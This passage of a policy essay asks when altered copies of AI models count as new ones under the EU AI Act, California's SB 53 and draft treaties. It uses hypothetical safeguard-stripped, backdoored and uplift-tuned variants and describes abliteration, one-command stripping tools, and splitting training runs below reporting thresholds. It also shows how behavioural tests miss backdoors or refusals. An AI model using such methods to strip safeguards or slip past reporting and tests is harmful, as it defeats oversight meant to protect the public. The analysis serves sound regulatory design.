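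That defence depends on whether the developer's duties are in force. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may still cover a "release" made now. A developer could therefore retrain an old model heavily, sell it under a new name and keep the later deadline. A customer that did the same work would presumably have to comply at once.

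The defence is even weaker for an international register, because a government that wants to know what models its rival has will care little which company did the training. If the agreement uses a compute threshold to decide what parties must report, the threshold should apply to the original developer too.

### Splitting a modification

A company could also make the extended copy in two steps of 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, each 20 per cent of P's compute, so that neither crosses the threshold alone. Orrick notes that the Commission has not specified whether successive modifications add up. The firm advises companies to keep a running total in case they do, since the AI Act relies on cumulative compute elsewhere.

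Adding up one company's work would be easy, but it is harder when the work passes from one company to another. Suppose that each company in a chain starts from the previous company's copy, and that the "original model" in the one-third rule means that copy. Each company could add a third of all the compute used so far without exceeding the threshold. After n companies the total would be (4/3)ⁿ times P's compute, so eight companies could raise it almost tenfold without any of them becoming a provider.

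No one is likely to organise a chain of eight companies just to avoid paperwork, and a company that commissioned the work would probably count as the one doing it. But a shorter chain could arise without any intent to avoid the rules. For example, an unconnected company might add 2×10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, taking the total past the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The outside company used only 22 per cent as much compute as the original training, so it does not meet the indicative criterion, and apparently nobody has to notify the Commission.

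The AI Office anticipated this problem in its consultation paper, which included a combined-compute test for parents without systemic risk. The modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties if the original compute and the modification compute together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that it knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed those risks, because the parent had been below the threshold. The final rule for modifiers omits this test, which looks like a loss.

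California's running total solves only part of the problem. If one company trains a model with 6×10²⁵ operations and another adds 6×10²⁵ more, the result is a frontier model under SB 53, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

A treaty could close both gaps by counting all training since the last declared ancestor, whoever did it. In P's case, a new declaration would be required once the additions passed 8×10²⁵ FLOP, so the second step of the split extended copy would trigger it. The company taking that step would need to know how much training earlier companies had done, so each altered copy would have to come with a record of its training.

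### Compute and danger

The most important objection for the three hazardous variants is that the amount of training may not reflect how dangerous a variant is. Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Conversely, if a company used 9×10²⁵ FLOP to teach P several minor languages, the result would count as a new model with systemic risk under a compute threshold, even if it was no more dangerous than P.

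The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. It prefers compute because even small companies can estimate it fairly easily, and because the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to classify models by. Compute also suits a treaty because a laboratory knows roughly how much a run will take before starting it, and so can give notice in advance. The laboratory can't measure what a variant does until it has made it.

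These are good reasons to use compute for some purpose, but they do not show that the threshold should be one third. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and that many cheap ways of improving a finished model raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If that is even roughly right, alterations that use far less compute than the one-third threshold can change a model's capabilities significantly.

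Williams and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the wider case for and against regulating those who modify other people's models. In favour, they point out that modifiers can remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities, sometimes unintentionally. These changes can undo whatever a regulator has required of the original developer, who cannot predict them all.

One argument against regulating people and companies that modify models is that there are many of them and most are harmless. When Williams and colleagues wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others, and a Microsoft service that allows fine-tuning had grown from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. A small company may know too little about the parent model to find the risks it has created, and compliance costs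 would burden it more than a large company. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused a given harm.

They would have regulators start by requiring the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, alongside voluntary guidance for everyone. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They accept that if the rules covered only the original developers, a regulator could not step in directly when the safeguards failed, and nervous developers might restrict useful modifications.

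The large number of fine-tuned models is a weaker objection to an international agreement than to a general law, because the agreement would cover only variants of declared models, and there might be a few dozen declared models in the world. Most companies on Hugging Face would never alter one. But if a declared model's weights were public, thousands of people might alter it, and an agreement that required full tests from each of them would be unworkable.

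A short notice would be a much lighter burden than the EU's full set of provider duties, so an agreement could reasonably require it at a threshold well below one third. But a threshold low enough to cover the stripped copy would be one ten-millionth of P's compute, and would also cover nearly every law firm and hospital that adapted P to its own vocabulary. To separate the stripped copy from those adaptations, the rule has to depend on what the training did to the model, either instead of compute or alongside it, as Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed.

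## A variant is new when its behaviour or its risk changes

A compute threshold may treat the safeguard-stripped copy of Model P the same as a law firm's copy fine-tuned on old contracts, even though the first would help someone make a nerve agent and the second would refuse. If governments sign an agreement because some models are dangerous, it seems natural to judge an altered copy by what it does rather than by how much work went into it.

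Some alterations also involve no training to measure. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a regulator could measure the size of an alteration and marks cost, compute and data as inapplicable to quantisation. A rule about behaviour would cover quantisation and any methods engineers invent later. It would also ignore changes that can't affect the model's answers, such as saving the weights in a different file format.

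Pacchiardi and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is one of six external studies from a project that, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's general test for modifiers concerns results (generality, capabilities and systemic risk), but its only indicator is compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose ways of measuring the change in behaviour directly, though they accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

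### Comparing capability profiles

Their preferred method uses capability profiles, which are short lists of scores, one per broad ability. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre starts from 14 abilities, based partly on research into human intelligence, and keeps the four that its authors think matter most for general-purpose models. Testers grade each question by how much of each ability it demands, then examine how the model's success changes as the demands rise.

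The table gives invented scores for P and for two successive alterations of it.

| Ability | What it covers | P | After first alteration | After second alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | Finding the relevant items in a stream of information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | Understanding and producing meaningful content | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
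| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples and instructions | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Working with numbers, rules and probabilities | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

To compare two profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues take the difference in each ability, ignore its sign, and add up the results:

distance = |difference 1| + |difference 2| + |difference 3| + |difference 4|

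The first alteration moves the model 0.5 away from P, and the second moves it another 0.4, leaving the final copy 0.9 from P.

They also considered using only the largest single difference, but that would be 0.5 after both the first and second alterations, so the second would not register. They prefer the sum because it includes every ability and successive steps add up, if the steps affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction. If one step raised reasoning by 0.5 and the next lowered it by 0.5, the steps would add up to 1.0 even though the final copy would match P.

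This property would help with the problem of split modifications. If every company in a chain reported how far it had moved the model, the body running an agreement could add up the distances. Measurement error aside, the total would be at least as large as the actual distance from P.

However, a sum of 0.8 could mean a barely noticeable gain of 0.2 in each ability or a gain of 0.8 in one, and the larger gain is probably more worrying. The sum also treats losses like gains, so a badly compressed copy could count as new because it had become less capable. An agreement concerned with danger could count only increases and set a separate limit on the gain in any one ability.

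### Comparing answers question by question

The other method uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to compare the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA to study what happens when one AI model grades or trains another.

Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. If two unrelated models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, they will both be right on about 81 per cent. CAPA therefore measures how much they agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

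CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. For one question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose P gives the four options 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a copy gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying the two figures for each option and adding the products gives 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.46. The formula uses the average observed agreement over all the questions.

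The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. If the models are well calibrated, a₁ and a₂ match their accuracies. The first product is the chance that both models pick the right answer. The rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the n − 1 wrong options.

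If both models have an accuracy of 0.8 and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × ⅓, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, then

CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

So the models achieve 28 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often. Pacchiardi and colleagues would treat an altered model as distinct if its CAPA score against the original fell below a fixed threshold.

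A fixed CAPA threshold can fail when models are unsure of their answers. If P gave a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on every question and split the rest evenly among the three wrong ones, its observed agreement with an exact duplicate would be 0.64 + 3 × 0.0667², or 0.653. The expected agreement would be the same, so CAPA would be 0 even though the models are identical. A regulator would have to score P against itself first and then measure how far below that score the fine-tuned copy fell.

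The regulator could instead use the simpler version of CAPA, which gives probability 1 to the answer a model chooses and 0 to the others. Exact duplicates then score 1 if they choose consistently. If the law firm's copy chose the same answer as P on 97 per cent of the questions and both were 80 per cent accurate, the copy would score about 0.91. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this version predicted behaviour less well in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

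### What the two measures miss

Stripping P's safeguards leaves its reasoning much as it was, so the copy's capability profile could stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change its risk even when its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this for future work.

CAPA could also miss the stripped copy because its calculation can leave out refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking only at the probabilities for the answer labels, such as A or B, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose that, on a question about pathogens, P gives 0.9 to the first word of a refusal, 0.07 to the correct label and 0.03 to the others, while the stripped copy gives 0.7 to the correct label and 0.3 to the others. After rescaling, the two models look identical. Drafters could fix this quite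 easily by counting a refusal as an extra answer, or by recording what share of an agreed set of harmful requests each model refuses.

The backdoored copy is harder to deal with, because testers would find no change on either measure unless they happened to include the trigger in a question.

The two methods treat the uplift-tuned copy differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that capability profiles suit a rule about broad changes, and that a model would not count as distinct for improving at a few specific tasks. CAPA can detect such an improvement if the testers choose the right questions. Suppose P answers 50 per cent of a set of hacking questions correctly. After further training, the copy gets 70 per cent right because it corrects some of P's mistakes, and its other answers stay the same. On the simpler version of CAPA it scores about 0.67, well below the law firm's copy. But the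 score would be the same if the accuracies were reversed, so the testers would also have to check which model did better.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. Comparing individual answers would require either a narrow set of questions, which would not represent the whole model, or an impractically large one. An international agreement might well choose differently, because its drafters would probably care more about a sharp improvement in designing pathogens than about a slight improvement at everything. A narrow set of questions about dangerous subjects would suit them.

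Neither method comes with a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that choosing one is mostly a policy decision and may require data they did not have on how many altered models each possible threshold would class as distinct. The threshold must allow for some variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Two governments that agreed to use capability profiles would still have to negotiate the threshold.

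### Compute plus a scan for consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Hacker and the operations management professor Holweg propose a test that relies less on measurement. They considered two simpler approaches before settling on it.

One option was to presume that any fine-tuning is substantial unless thorough testing shows that the model's risks have not materially changed. They think this fits the AI Act's focus on risk, but it would burden small companies that may not know how to run such tests. The other option was to treat small modifications as insubstantial by default and rely on a compute threshold, as the AI Office proposed. They reject this simple and predictable rule because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically. Compute thresholds also don't apply to some changes, such as a new system prompt (standing instructions that a company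 gives the model before any user's question).

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could be harmed by the modification and how. It comes from engineering methods in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold or if the scan finds a major risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. They concede that one third may seem high, but they think it justifiable if a scan always accompanies it.

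A company that fine-tunes a model on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but one that used hate speech would fail it, however small the dataset. Hacker and Holweg class the removal of safeguards by changing a model's weights as typically substantial, even though it takes little compute, whereas the Commission's guidelines leave that case in doubt.

They would also judge a developer's changes to its own models, which the Commission does not. A developer's new version could count as a new model if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if it behaved qualitatively differently on standard tests, for example by posing different risks. Higher benchmark scores alone would generally not be enough.

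Part of their reasoning would be dangerous in a treaty. They say a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. But they would also treat it as insubstantial if it reduced several kinds of risk and increased only one, provided the reduced risks were the ones most relevant to the system's intended purpose. A copy of P that discriminated less, made fewer factual errors and gave better help with nerve agents might then count as insubstantially modified. An agreement would have to require each serious risk to be judged separately, as the EU's Code of Practice does when a model is compared with a safer one.

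The main weakness is that whoever modifies the model also scans it for risks. Deciding whether a risk is "major" takes judgement, and a laboratory has an incentive to be lenient. Within the EU, regulators and courts can correct a lenient judgement. Rival governments would need to rely less on opinion, by agreeing on a list of consequences that always count as major, such as the loss of safeguards or a measurable gain in hacking ability.

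Hacker and Holweg suggest that companies that make substantial modifications should carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while the rest should only analyse and document the likely consequences. This is close to the distinction between a new declaration and a short notice.

### Substantial modification in European and Californian law

For high-risk systems, the AI Act already uses a test based on results. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

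Schnurr traces the idea to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. The Blue Guide does not require repeating tests on aspects the change did not affect. If an agreement adopted the same rule, a company that retrained P to be better at hacking would not have to repeat P's tests for biological weapons, provided it could show that the retraining had not affected what those tests measure.

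Schnurr wants EU guidance to list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risk, such as replacing its guardrails or changing its safety thresholds. He also points to draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which companies consider whether an update creates new ways to attack the software or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. Those questions would suit a treaty better than the question about purpose.

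Article 3(23) cannot be applied directly to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose for a modification to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that asking whether a change affects compliance also does little to show whether new obligations apply. The exception for planned changes would be easier to adopt, but P's developer could then exempt thirty stripped copies just by announcing them in its declaration. An agreement with this exception would have to limit it to changes whose risks the developer had already assessed and guarded against. There is also little experience to learn from, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

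California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to decide for themselves what counts as a "substantially modified version". Under the law's text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The law firm Goodwin notes that a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

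This lets outsiders read each company's test and hold the company to it. But a company can comply by writing a lenient test and following it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantially modified versions, but they do not have to publish how they identify them. Under an international agreement with this rule, two laboratories could make the same change to their models and only one would have to report it.

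SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A developer would not have to report a stripped copy that it kept inside the laboratory or gave only to outside testers.

### The four variants of P

The table shows how the proposed tests would probably treat P's variants. "New" means the variant would need its own declaration if an agreement adopted the test.

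| Variant of P | Capability profile | CAPA | Compute and consequence scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-stripped copy | Not new | Not new, unless refusals count as answers | New, because removing the safeguards raises a major risk |
| Backdoored copy | Not new | Not new, unless the questions contain the trigger | New if the trigger is harmful and the people doing the scan know about it |
| Uplift-tuned copy | Probably not new, because the gain is narrow | New if the questions cover the dangerous task and the threshold is strict | New |
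| Extended copy | New if the extra training improved it broadly | Probably new | New on compute alone |

The capability profile, which Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer, may identify only the extended copy, and a compute threshold does that with less work. That is a poor result for a method meant to improve on compute thresholds, although they designed it for a different question. The consequence scan does much better on the three hazardous copies, but mainly because their makers know what they set out to do, so it would work less well on a copy that became dangerous by accident.

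A behavioural test could also prevent an unnecessary declaration if P's developer used 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP on the extended copy and it still behaved almost exactly like P. Hacker and Holweg's test would normally count that copy as new because it crosses the compute threshold, but the developer could use the behavioural results as evidence that it isn't.

### Paying for the tests

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that finding out whether a model's behaviour has changed significantly may be "moderately burdensome". The total burden would be large for thousands of variants.

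Testing takes little computing but a lot of work from specialists, who have to write questions about dangerous subjects, draw out the model's full abilities and judge its answers. Running 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each through a copy of P takes about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is a thirtieth of the computing it took to strip the copy's safeguards.

Testers could save some of that work by having another AI model grade the answers, but they would need to choose it carefully. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and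 the small Qwen model 41. Inspectors should therefore avoid grading a variant of P with P or a model closely related to it.

To reduce costs, Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and the modified model and analysing only the differences. This also helps to allocate blame, because if only the modified model produces a harmful answer, the modification is probably responsible. Testers need access to the original, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. Laboratories are unlikely to deposit their most valuable weights where a rival government might obtain them. But the comparison could work without the weights if P's declaration included its test scores and its answers to each question, and if inspectors kept the questions secret.

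Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest replacing most of the testing with indicators that are easier to measure. Researchers would apply a common method of alteration to several models at different strengths and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the strength of the alteration reliably predicted the change, a regulator could limit the strength instead of testing every copy. This is still only a proposal, and such an indicator would miss any change that capability profiles don't measure.

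### Knowing the result too late

A laboratory can test a copy only once it exists. By then somebody could steal the copy, and if the agreement forbade such models, the laboratory would already have broken the agreement.

This matters less for dangers that arise from release than for theft or anything the model might do inside the laboratory. A developer can finish training, run the tests and delay release until it has filed the declaration, which is roughly how SB 53's transparency reports work.

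Developers who deliberately make a hazardous copy know what they are trying to produce, so they can give notice in advance. A team that sets out to remove P's refusals can say so when it requests the chips. An agreement could require notice whenever the purpose of the training is to weaken safeguards, improve a dangerous ability or plant a backdoor. A laboratory might lie about its purpose, but a later test could expose the lie if the copy has weakened safeguards or an improved dangerous ability.

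Accidental changes remain a problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether, before releasing a model, a developer could calculate the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. Without one, a government that wants warning of an unexpectedly dangerous copy has to require notice of the training before its results are known.

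## Every sizeable training run is declared, whatever it started from

One way to get that notice is to make parties declare training runs instead of models. A laboratory then reports how much compute it is about to use to change some weights. Nobody has to decide whether the result is a new model or a new version of the old one, because no duty depends on the answer.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is the most detailed text of this kind. Parties would register their large chip clusters and report their training runs. A training run means any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A run's starting point affects only how large the run is allowed to be.

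| Compute used in one run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report | No report |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval beforehand | Report and approval beforehand |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval beforehand | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. This assumes a faster, less precise number format than the one behind the times given earlier for P's variants. Model P would reach the reporting line after about 4 billion tokens of further training and the ban after about 42 billion. Few law firms or hospitals would have enough text to reach even the lower figure. Under the EU's one-third criterion, an outside company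 could use 800 times as much compute to train P further as the draft's ban allows before it became a provider.

### How a laboratory reports a run

Before a reportable run starts, the party must give the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China at the facility must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

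Once training has started, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through, and for the finished model. It can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the technical body approves a list of small changes in advance, and the laboratory reports each change when it makes it. This is similar to the declared plans that Schnurr discusses, except that the technical body must agree to the list, so a laboratory can't give itself leeway by writing a vague one.

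Reporting by run also lets one report cover all of a run's checkpoints. A long run can leave hundreds of them, each technically a variant of the parent.

The approval step gives each of the two governments a veto over the other's fine-tuning above 10²² FLOP, which may be hard to negotiate. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, proposes a milder version. A run is approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give itself more time. The agency would also withhold the details of a declared run from other governments unless it found a violation, while Scher and colleagues would pass all the details to Washington and Beijing. Laboratories would presumably prefer the milder version, but a government that distrusted the agency would not.

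### Why compute, and why beforehand

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists, and that outsiders can check a compute figure by monitoring the chips. Compute also correlates with cost and, roughly, with capability.

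Compute is only a rough guide to capability. MIRI accepts that better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from less compute. It also says that researchers understand the link between compute and capability fairly well for pre-training but are much less sure about it for post-training. This is a serious limitation for a rule about variants, because people make most variants by post-training.

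The thresholds would also become less effective over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and says recent data suggest a faster decline. It imagines the agreement taking effect in one to two years. By then, at the slower rate, a run just under 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes three to nine times as much compute today. To counter this, the draft bans much of the research that drives the trend and lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

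### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft leaves these models in use, because many have public weights and no government could stop people from running them. Training them further counts as post-training, which the draft limits to 10²³ FLOP.

If P predated the agreement, nobody could legally build it again, because it used 240 times the maximum for a new model. But anyone who already held P could keep using it and train it further, up to the post-training limit. The most capable models in legal use would therefore probably be old ones and their variants. While that lasted, the post-training limit would matter more than the better-known limit of 10²⁴.

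### Whether runs add up

The draft's thresholds apply to each run separately, and no clause adds up successive runs on the same model. P's developer could in principle make the extended copy legally in 960 runs of 10²³ FLOP each. This is a minor loophole, because inspectors would have to approve every run and would presumably notice the pattern.

The gap below the reporting line is more worrying. The makers of the uplift-tuned copy could split its 2.4×10²² FLOP of training into three runs of 8×10²¹ FLOP each, and would not have to report any of them.

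An inspector could object that three stages with one goal are a single "computational process". Scher and colleagues' summary also describes the limits as applying to total training compute, and they say the cap on post-training exists to prevent large modifications of old models. Both points favour adding the runs together. Negotiators should settle the question in the text, so that two nuclear powers are not left arguing about it when force is already an option. Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and other parties may respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort.

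### Small runs and restricted research

Unlike the draft's training limits, its research restrictions apply however little compute is used. They cover new methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or drastically cut the compute needed to train them, as well as methods designed to get around the thresholds.

A team that used 10²⁰ FLOP to test a much better way of fine-tuning could therefore break the agreement, even though the article on training exempts runs of that size from oversight. The two provisions are compatible if one governs the research and the training article governs only the run, but the draft would be clearer if it said so.

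These restrictions do little about the hazardous variants. A team that strips P's safeguards with a well-known method has not advanced the science of training. A team that trains P on hacking exercises by ordinary methods probably has not either, particularly since the draft does not restrict research on specific applications. The restrictions cover small runs when the method is new, however dangerous or harmless the resulting copy is.

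### The four variants under the draft

| Variant of P | Further compute, in FLOP | Outcome if P predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-stripped copy | 2.4×10¹⁹ | No report, at about one four-hundredth of the reporting line |
| Backdoored copy | 2.4×10¹⁹ | No report, for the same reason |
| Uplift-tuned copy | 2.4×10²² | Report and approval beforehand |
| Extended copy | 9.6×10²⁵ | Ban, at 960 times the limit |

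The draft handles the uplift-tuned copy well, whereas the EU's compute criterion and the capability profiles would both probably miss it. Inspectors would see the training data and could refuse the run before the copy existed. But the run is only slightly above the size that must be declared. If the team managed with 4 billion well-chosen tokens instead of 10 billion, it would not have to declare the run.

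The draft deliberately leaves the stripped and backdoored copies unreported. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence, and removing P's refusals brings it no closer to that. The draft has a carve-out procedure for activities such as safety evaluations, but these two copies are so far below the reporting threshold that they would not need it. An agreement that was also meant to prevent biological attacks or sabotage would need to address them.

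### Declaring every variant

Drafters could close this gap by removing the lower threshold, so that every altered copy must be declared. The register would then include the stripped and backdoored copies, and nobody could avoid the rule by splitting a training run into smaller ones. Neither version of the draft treaty does this.

The rule would have to refer to variants rather than training runs, because people can remove safeguards with little or no training in the usual sense. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes "abliteration", which suppresses the patterns in a model's internal calculations associated with refusing. It is debatable whether this "optimises" the parameters, which the draft's definition of a training run requires.

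The obvious objection is the number of variants. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, more than three times Williams and colleagues' figure. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report, gives an increase of 530,000 models from January to July 2026, or about 2,500 a day. A great many of these are variants, though some are original models or duplicates.

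Counts for individual developers' model families give a better idea of how many derivatives there are. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. New Qwen derivatives were appearing at a rate of 180 to 210 a day. By the autumn report the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes copies hosted elsewhere. An agreement would need to define a derivative before anyone could say how many declarations to expect.

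None of these figures includes variants that companies keep to themselves, so the real total is higher.

Processing the notices might be manageable. If an official spent ten minutes on each of 2,500 notices a day, the work would take about fifty people, and software could do much of it. Testing would be harder to manage, since even one hour of a specialist's time per copy would require more than 300 people.

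Getting people to file the notices would be harder still. A treaty binds governments, which would have to find everyone who alters a model and make them report it. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face, and 61 per cent of them had published only one such model. Many use screen names. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do the computation needed to strip even a model as large as P in less than an hour. If most people ignored the rule, undeclared copies would be normal, so an inspector who found one in a data centre could no longer infer much from it, and the violations that matter could become harder to spot.

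Exempting unpopular copies would leave far fewer to declare. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because a group that strips P for its own use won't publish the result.

### Only a few parents

Supporters of the strict rule can reply that it need only cover variants of declared models. The Qwen family gives a rough idea of how many that would be. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, so 170,000 derivatives come to about 370 for each. If 50 to 100 models with public weights were declared under an agreement, and each had as many variants as the average Qwen model, there would be roughly 18,000 to 37,000 variants to report. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because declared models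 would mostly be very large and people prefer to download small ones. 华尔街见闻 also reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1 per cent of downloads.

However, people do alter the largest models. In late October, Hugging Face's list of trending models included an "abliterated" copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The copy had 748 billion parameters, almost twice as many as P, and about 27,000 downloads. DeepSeek had last updated the original eleven days earlier.

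A rule limited to variants of declared models would also have to cover variants of those variants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that people had altered at least twice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models into family trees, with an original model at the root of each. A register could use the same structure, with one tree for each declared model, provided people truthfully reported which model they started from.

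### Only the hazardous kinds

Drafters could also require notice only for named kinds of variant, such as copies without safeguards. The numbers are then much smaller.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used an AI model to classify 17,727 candidates. It found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original models with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 were compressed copies of those models that were easier to run. The rest were mostly merged models, along with 178 datasets. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models, or less than 2%.

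In late 2025 a tool called Heretic let users strip a model with a single command, and the output of original stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, or about eleven a day. An international body could read that many short notices, and most would not concern it, because the people who make these copies favour models small enough for a home computer. About 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

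Compressed copies need a separate decision. Compression changes the weights, so each of the 8,164 copies is a separate variant, and together they outnumber the originals by more than two to one. Requiring a notice for each would add little, since an inspector who knows about the stripped model already knows what its compressed copies can do. But the copies also make stripped models hard to withdraw because, as 10a Labs points out, they survive on other accounts and sites after the original disappears. A notice for the original could record whether its weights are public. If they are, everyone should assume that copies exist.

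If the two limits were combined, so that only hazardous variants of declared models needed a notice, there would probably be a few hundred cases a year or fewer from public sites. That is a realistic number to add to the reports on runs above 10²² FLOP. The notice requirement would work best for laboratories and companies that governments already supervise, and least well for people acting alone.

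It would also work better for stripped copies than for backdoored ones. 10a Labs could find its repositories largely through keyword searches because people who strip models for the public say that they have done so. Somebody who publishes a copy of P with a harmful backdoor will describe it as an ordinary improvement, even if they have a duty to report backdoors.

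## How little training it takes to make a model more dangerous

A compute threshold can pick out dangerous variants only if making a model dangerous takes a lot of training. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly measured how much it takes. The amount differs greatly depending on whether the training removes a model's refusals or teaches it something it did not know.

### Lost safeguards

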